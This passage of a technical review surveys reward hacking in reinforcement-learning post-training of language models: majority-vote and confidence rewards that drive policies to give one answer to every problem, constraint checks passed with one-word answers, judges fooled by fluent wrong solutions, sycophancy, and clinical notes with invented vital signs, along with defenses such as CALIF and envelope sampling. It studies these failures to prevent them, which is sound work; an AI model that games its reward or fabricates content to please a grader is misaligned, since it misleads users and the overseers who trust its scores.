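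The theorem's conditions are also too broad as printed, because they allow any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 45 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. This is the usual picture of an exploited reward model, where the proxy is informative up to a point and misleading beyond it.

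Khalaf and colleagues deliberately created this situation in their first experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. As n grew, the true reward rose and then fell. When the two rewards disagreed only in the top 5%, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. This rule picks randomly among the n responses but favors high scores, and the strength of that preference can be adjusted.

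The second experiment used proxies that had learned their errors in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped, and then tested selection on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some runs the true reward peaked and then declined, and stopping at the threshold or using the softer rule avoided that decline. When a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, it was best not to select by it at all.

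To find the threshold, their algorithm needs true scores for a sample of responses, from a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model. Proxy percentiles cannot replace these scores because they don't show where true quality begins to fall. In the example with the 0.1% exploit, the average proxy percentile keeps rising, from 0.92 for the best of 11 samples to 0.97 for the best of 31 and 0.99 for the best of 121.

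## What happens when the policy's samples also decide which answers are right?

Training then makes the policy more confident in the answers it already favors, whether they are right or wrong. This often raises accuracy at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample is. But in long runs on large problem sets, policies have learned to give nearly the same answer to every problem, which earns full reward even though almost all of the answers are wrong.

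Designers use these rewards for problems without an answer key. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) uses the majority reward described earlier, taking its label from a vote among 64 responses and then training on 32 of them. Confidence rewards need no vote because they score a response by how probable the policy found it. In both designs, the policy's own outputs set the reward threshold and define what counts as correct.

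### A wrong answer with a small lead

Suppose 40% of a policy's samples for a problem give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one, and the other 25% are scattered. In a very large group, the wrong answer almost always wins the vote. The average reward is then 0.40 and the accuracy 0.35. Each update makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the most that one round can change. If the majority answer has share p, and the update maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from the current policy, the new share is

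p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), and the probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor. This table uses a β of about 1.44, which doubles the odds each round. The last column swaps the two leading answers, so the right one starts with 40%.

| Rounds | Average reward | Accuracy if the wrong answer leads | Accuracy if the right answer leads |
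|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

The reward curves are identical and approach 1 in both cases, but accuracy goes to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. Nobody could tell from the reward alone which was happening.

He, Zuo and colleagues call this process sharpening. They argue that every reward based on a policy's own agreement or confidence amplifies existing preferences instead of adding knowledge. They state a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and its share rises every round. Those assumptions are slightly too weak, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 1. The result also depends on measuring divergence from the current policy. With a fixed reference policy, the share in the table could never rise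 above 0.57.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two of the other problems and from right to wrong on one.

### When the vote is close

In smaller groups, the most common answer overall doesn't always win the vote. With 64 samples, the right answer in the example would win about a third of the time despite its smaller share, and a few chance wins early in training could put it ahead permanently.

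Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. If two answers start nearly level and each has its own adjustable score, the runner-up eventually takes over with probability

Pr[σY > g/√η],

where g is the initial gap between the two scores, η the step size, Y a standard normal variable and σ a measure of the noise in the votes. Smaller steps favor the initial leader, because more votes count before either answer pulls ahead. In one simulated question with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

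A language model's answers share parameters, so when training lowers the probability of less popular answers, it can also lower that of whichever leading answer is more closely connected to them. Training on several questions at once adds interference. When Hwang and colleagues trained models on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, the answer that led initially won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% without shared parameters.

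Once the policy strongly favors one answer, it tends to keep it. On 1,792 questions where one option had reached a probability of 95%, the policy never switched to another option during further training. These results cover single-letter answers, and the policy may behave differently on long written solutions.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Majority voting has produced large gains even when most of the labels were wrong. *TTRL* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, although only 37% of the initial labels were correct. The paper attributes the gain to the rewards, 92% of which were correct. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match a wrong label either, so they correctly earn a reward of 0.

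That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has a 17% share, while the right answer has 5%. The other 78% of responses are correctly scored as failures, but the right answers get the same negative advantage, and training reinforces only wrong answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. Here it gives each wrong answer that matches the label an advantage of +2.2.

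The improvement on such a problem must therefore come from updates on other problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this by computing two updates from the same responses, one with majority labels and one with true labels. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the combined update raised the estimated probability of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

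Errors cancel when they push the parameters in unrelated directions. If 100 wrong labels each contribute an error of size 1 in such directions, the total error is about √100 = 10, not 100. Updates from correct labels partly share a direction, so their total grows roughly in proportion to the number of problems. In a large enough batch, the correct updates can then outweigh the errors, even if there are many.

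Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels and estimating the cosine between the resulting update and the true one, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share systematically, by choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, reduced it to 0.29. Flipping about 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Majority-vote errors affected the update like random ones, with an estimated cosine of about 1 on all five models tested.

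This is the strongest defense of majority voting, but it applies to individual updates. When Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps, true labels still gave better results on MATH-500:

| Training labels | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Gain in accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

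Majority training mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would have reached by voting, as expected from sharpening, although the model also learned to solve some new problems. The runs lasted only 26 steps. Over the nine steps that the researchers checked, errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if they were unrelated.

### One answer for every problem

Longer training can lead to a different failure. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards on three sets of math problems. On two of them, it matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. The third, DAPO, is a harder set of 17,398 problems that shares its name with the algorithm. There, accuracy on separate tests at first kept pace with training with true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at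 75% of that training's final performance, and then collapsed.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If every response to every problem ends in "1", every vote is unanimous and every response earns full reward. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

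In the worked example, the policy could still raise its reward from 0.40 to 1 if the label were fixed at the wrong answer that started with 40%, so the error lies in the label itself. Always answering "1", by contrast, works because the labels change with the policy. If every problem kept its initial label, this strategy would earn a reward only on problems whose label was already 1.

This fits another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, which used fixed labels from the untrained model. Training became much more stable and performed about as well as with labels updated during training. But old labels may slow learning. In Wilson and colleagues' run, labels from the untrained model gave only 63% of the useful part of the update by step 20, compared with 98% for current labels.

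He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tried five rewards based on the policy's own agreement or confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, group size and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

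### Rewarding confidence directly

A simple confidence reward is log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave its own response. Its average over the policy's samples is

Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x),

which is the negative of the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. The highest possible value is 0, which the policy reaches by always writing the same response to a given prompt. As with a majority vote, that response can be wrong.

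Policies can also exploit how confidence rewards treat length. He, Zuo and colleagues report that rewards based on raw probability tend to make responses very short. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Rewards for low entropy per token often make responses longer, because the policy can pad them with predictable repetition.

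These errors push in a similar direction on every problem, so a larger batch doesn't cancel them. When Wilson and colleagues compared updates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the update from a confidence reward had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true update, or 0.97 after they controlled for length. On two Llama models, the length-controlled similarity was only 0.76 to 0.79.

### What predicts when a model collapses

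He, Zuo and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to the model's prior, meaning how well its confidence matches correctness before training. They measure this by training a model on majority rewards and recording the step when fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true answers.

Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse when their own samples decided which answers were right also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The first model collapsed at step 34 and gained only 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary training. The last collapsed at step 383 and gained 17.1 points. The collapse step tracked these gains better than the common comparison of a model's success rate in 256 attempts with its rate in one.

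Five of the seven models came from the Qwen family, so the pattern may not hold as well in other model families. The researchers' measure, as they define it, requires checking whether the rewards agree with the true answers, although they say it doesn't need those answers.

Other results also suggest that prior ability matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that TTRL added 21.3 and 28.4 points on two tasks that suited Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.3 points on a third, where the model started at 1.5%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder problems.

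### Keeping the early gains

Collapse after hundreds of steps matters less if training stops before then. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several test sets, so a small set of problems with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to choose when to stop. This still requires some true answers, but far fewer than labeling every training problem.

They also delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through this subset and reached a level comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. They could pick the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the untrained model's samples agreed most often.

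A small training set can also be safer. In 600-step runs, He, Zuo and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. With a few dozen problems, the policy can settle on a separate answer to each one. The samples in every group then agree, so the updates stop before the policy learns to give the same answer to every problem. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep producing updates that reward consistency.

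This helps explain why the method has worked well on small benchmarks, where the aim is to improve on a particular set of questions. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition set, and its accuracy rose and then held steady on those problems and AIME 2024. The same model collapsed when trained on DAPO. Even training on 32 problems whose majority labels were almost all wrong improved its AIME 2024 results, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that useful changes can come from other problems.

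A stable training run can still make a model worse at individual problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AMC problems that a model's majority vote solved before training but that the model failed to solve reliably afterward. It attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

### Having the model check its own work

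A model can also judge each response separately instead of counting votes. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes some search to find but only arithmetic to check. The model wrote solutions and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether each was correct.

Self-verification gave higher accuracy than an entropy reward for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

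The researchers classify self-verification as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution works. But the model still judges whether it does, and its judgments remained unreliable in this experiment. The runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps, so they don't show that self-verification would outlast the most stable majority-vote runs. Checking solutions was also easier here than on most problems, where it can be nearly as hard as finding them.

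### Adding confidence to an outside check

*Self-Aligned Reward* uses the policy's probabilities without letting them decide which answers are right. Its reward is

R = C + α · (P(a) − P(a | q)) / P(a),

where C is 1 if the answer a matches a known solution and 0 otherwise, and the second part is limited to between −α and α. P is perplexity, which measures how hard the policy finds a text to predict. A perplexity of 5 means that its tokens are, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among five equally likely options. P(a | q) is the answer's perplexity when the policy sees the question, and P(a) is its perplexity without it. If these are 5 and 20, the fraction is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75.

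The term favors text that depends on the question. A detail from the question scores highly the first time the answer uses it, because it would be hard to predict without the question. Repeating the detail adds little, so the term also discourages padding. In the main experiments α is 0.2, so a correct answer always gets a reward of at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. The method also omits dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that would cancel that small weight when every answer in a group is correct.

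Compared with the same algorithm and a correctness reward alone, the combined reward raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points across four models and shortened answers by 13% to 45%. Tests on Qwen3-4B, averaged over five math benchmarks, show how much the outside check contributes:

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.0% | 765 |
| Correctness only | 69.1% | 1,031 |
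| Perplexity term only | 21.0% | 84 |
| Low entropy only | 55.5% | 1,229 |
| Correctness and low entropy | 69.9% | 936 |
| Correctness and perplexity term | 71.4% | 894 |

Without the outside check, the perplexity term cut accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model. The answers shrank to 84 tokens, probably because details taken from the question add the most reward near the start of an answer, while further reasoning tends to lower the average.

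## What changes when the threshold is anchored outside the current policy?

When the threshold is anchored outside the current policy, the policy can no longer shift it by changing its own samples. An exploit is still rewarded if the anchor scores it as highly as an honest response. Researchers in three recent studies took the anchor from a frozen copy of the model, from a judge calibrated on other models' answers, and from expert labels. Each approach reduced exploitation in their tests, but each has drawbacks that they only partly measured.

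### A range of likelihoods from the reference policy

Suppose a user asks a model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. A program can check the repetition but not the explanation. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts like this and rewarded each response for the share of constraints it satisfied. One model answered this prompt with the single word "config", which passed the repetition check.

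By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y, given a request x and constraints c, is proportional to p(c | y, x) · p(y | x). The program checks the first factor, whether y meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second, which is how probable y would be as an answer to the request alone.

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, estimates the second factor with ℓ(y), the average log-probability per token that the frozen reference policy gives the response when it sees only the request. Before training, the reference policy also writes one response with the constraints and one without them. The values of ℓ for these two responses, ℓ_0 and ℓ_1, mark out a range. If v is the share of constraints satisfied, and ℓ_0 is no greater than ℓ_1, the reward is:

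| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ_0 | v |
| From ℓ_0 to ℓ_1 | v + α if v is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ_1 | 0 |

In the main experiments α is 0.1, so an answer like "config" would still earn 1 if it fell below the range, while a proper answer within the range earns 1.1. That small difference can be enough because, when every response in a group satisfies all the constraints and none is above the range, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α, as it does with other side terms. This may be why values of α from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

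The upper limit is there because a policy can inflate likelihood with predictable, repetitive text. Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each limit contributes, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality from 1 to 10:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
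| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across five model configurations, training on the constraint check alone lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF ended at 4.59. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's response 1,065 times and the constraint-only response 222 times, with 213 ties. Counting ties as half a win gives CALIF a win rate of 78.10%.

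The frozen-reference limit on percentile rewards depended on a penalty for drifting from the reference. CALIF doesn't seem to need this penalty, since it still improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality without it. Ordinary training with a stronger penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, barely more than before training.

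CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points on average, compared with 18.0 for ordinary training. Some of ordinary training's gain came from nearly empty answers, so the difference overstates what a user would lose by choosing CALIF. On three benchmarks that also grade the content of responses, CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and ordinary training did so in 14.

### A judge calibrated on other models' answers

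Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with a judge of about 26 billion parameters. The judge reads the problem and the answer, without a known solution, and outputs a probability p that the final answer is correct. The reward adjusts this probability with two fitted numbers:

r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze them. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

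Over 100 training steps, the judge scored 25,600 answers from the changing policy. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by reward and averaged the gap between each band's mean reward and its share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a run whose judge used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities, calibrated on the same answers.

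The average reward also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. If the policy had found an exploit, the reward should have risen relative to accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge using ordinary probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

The difference between the two judges is within the evaluation noise, so better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. This may be partly because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of groups, which left either judge little to distinguish.

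The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge had been calibrated on a set in which 36% of answers were correct, and this kind of calibration carries over the success rate of its data. That would also explain why its probabilities were slightly too low on the full training set, where the policy solved most problems at least half the time.

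The evidence comes from one run per reward, only on math, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. A policy that much smaller than its judge may be unable to fool it in 100 steps.

### Frozen judges that training exploited

Other frozen judges have held up much less well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) calibrated several judges once, on samples taken before training, and then used them to train small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math. The table shows acceptance and accuracy on held-out problems for four of the judge-policy pairings, before training and after 150 steps.

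| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The accepted mistakes were often fluent solutions with one error. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the answer 0.82. Training on true labels instead of the judge's scores raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the judge's errors do not necessarily explain a flat result for the smaller policy.

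Training exploited a judge less deeply when the judge had been better at separating right from wrong answers beforehand (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings). Wang's judges scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 68% to 89% of the time. The figure for Agnihotri and Kapoor's, measured during training, was 96%. This gap probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although Wang also trained for longer and without a penalty for drift.

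*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring kept improving according to a stronger judge, while training against judges without reasoning led to severe exploitation. Both groups of policies eventually earned almost the maximum reward from their own judges, so training reward did not distinguish them.

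### Choosing which outputs an expert should label

Before training, Wang's judges already accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers at a cutoff that accepted 80% of correct ones. These mistakes were frequent enough to notice in advance, which is harder when mistakes are rare.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad. An expert would score the bad outputs −1 and the rest 0, while the judge scores the bad outputs +1 and the rest 0. Averaged over the model's own samples, the judge's error is only 0.02, and a set of eight labeled samples has a 92% chance of containing no bad output. If training then maximizes the judge's score with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of a bad output rise by a factor of exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, and 99.6% of outputs become bad.

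In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version. They consider K different bad outputs that together make up a share ε of the model's samples, and assume that a label corrects the judge only on the output it describes. Finding all the errors by labeling the model's own samples takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels. The best possible sampling method needs on the order of K log K, a hundred times fewer when ε is 1%.

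Their method, envelope sampling, reaches that scale by looking for outputs that training might favor. It starts by training a model against the uncorrected judge. If this model gives an output probability s, the method samples the output in proportion to

s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−d/β)), with d = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

This is the highest probability the output could reach after training against any reward close enough to the judge's. M limits the typical difference between the two rewards, and S limits the largest difference. In practice, the researchers draw outputs from the judge-trained model and keep rare ones more often. If exp(−d/β) is 0.1, an output with a probability of 1% is about five times as likely to be kept as one with a probability of 50%.

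One of their tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model chose between a correct answer and the user's wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement. The researchers computed the effect of training exactly instead of running it. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the original model's samples, but fell to 2.1% with the same number of labels on envelope samples.

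Another test involved training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, with a judge scoring the notes for completeness. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed an invented blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labeled notes, and Dandapanthula and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against the revised judge for 128 updates.

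| Source of the labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model's samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the gain over the untrained model is too small to count as an improvement. The "expert" was GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician. Rules written from labels on the original model's samples still reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs, while those written from envelope samples set it to zero.

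The reweighting may not have caused the improvement. After 64 updates, labeling samples taken directly from the judge-trained model left serious fabrications in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for envelope samples and 29 for the original model's samples. Reweighting did make a clear difference in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The judge-trained model mostly produced the most overrated one, so labels on its samples missed the others. However, envelope sampling also uses labels on rare outputs that are harmless.

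As with audits of group rewards, the placement of checks matters as well as their number. Wolf and colleagues studied repeated relabeling, which also labels outputs produced after optimization, but its performance gains shrank over successive rounds.

### A fixed bar can stop teaching

A fixed threshold stops distinguishing between responses once they all pass it, a problem already seen with fixed length budgets. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that fixed grading criteria can fail by giving uniformly low scores early in training and uniformly high ones later.

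*RARE* (2026) tested replacing such criteria in a script-writing task by continuing training from the same checkpoints with either the original criteria or a revised set. Models trained with the revised set wrote better scripts, and their lead grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

None of the three anchor studies tracked this loss of signal over training. Yoon and colleagues come closest, because CALIF's bonus is the same everywhere in the range and average quality ended almost where it started. When they based the bonus on a stronger model's quality scores, quality was higher for both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95). However, the models satisfied fewer constraints, and the evaluation reused the judge's grading prompt.

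### New kinds of output

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how well their judge scored unfamiliar material. Besides being overconfident on hard problems, it was unreliable on code, where answers with a raw score above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. The judge cannot run the code, so it can miss a case that a hidden test would catch. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labeled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

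*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the reward also affects how long an anchor stays useful. They froze a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution will be correct, and used its score as the only reward. When they used the score directly, after correcting for length, accuracy on a set of competition problems reached 29.2%, versus 25.0% with training on true labels. Accuracy then declined as the policy exploited the critic's remaining length bias.

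When the reward was instead 1 for scores above a cutoff and 0 for scores below it, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps and ended close to the result with true labels (41.1% against 41.8% over four test sets). Under this scheme, raising a score that is already above the cutoff does not increase the reward. But in another run, a limit of 1,024 tokens left almost every solution unfinished, unlike the solutions the critic had learned from, and test accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

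A trainer can recalibrate the threshold periodically instead of only once. *C-GRPO* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting error, assuming the policy changes smoothly. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps between recalibrations, while the average compute spent on recalibration per step is inversely proportional to that number. Recalibrating a quarter as often therefore uses a quarter of the compute and doubles the bound.

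### Faults in the anchor

CALIF assumes that the reference policy already answers the plain request well. If it doesn't, the range covers mediocre answers, and a better answer gets no reward if it is more predictable than the reference policy's answers. Yoon and colleagues checked that the method tolerates noise in the range's two limits, but they did not test it with a poor reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the judge's faults by comparing it with their stand-in expert, but they did not measure the stand-in's faults by comparing it with physicians.

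*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a policy can pick up a fault from its judge. Where judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse, and combining several judges into a jury did not fix this. Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers worked as well as rewarding matches to an answer key, and it avoided the faults that a judge passes on. But training did not beat the majority vote that the model could already produce.
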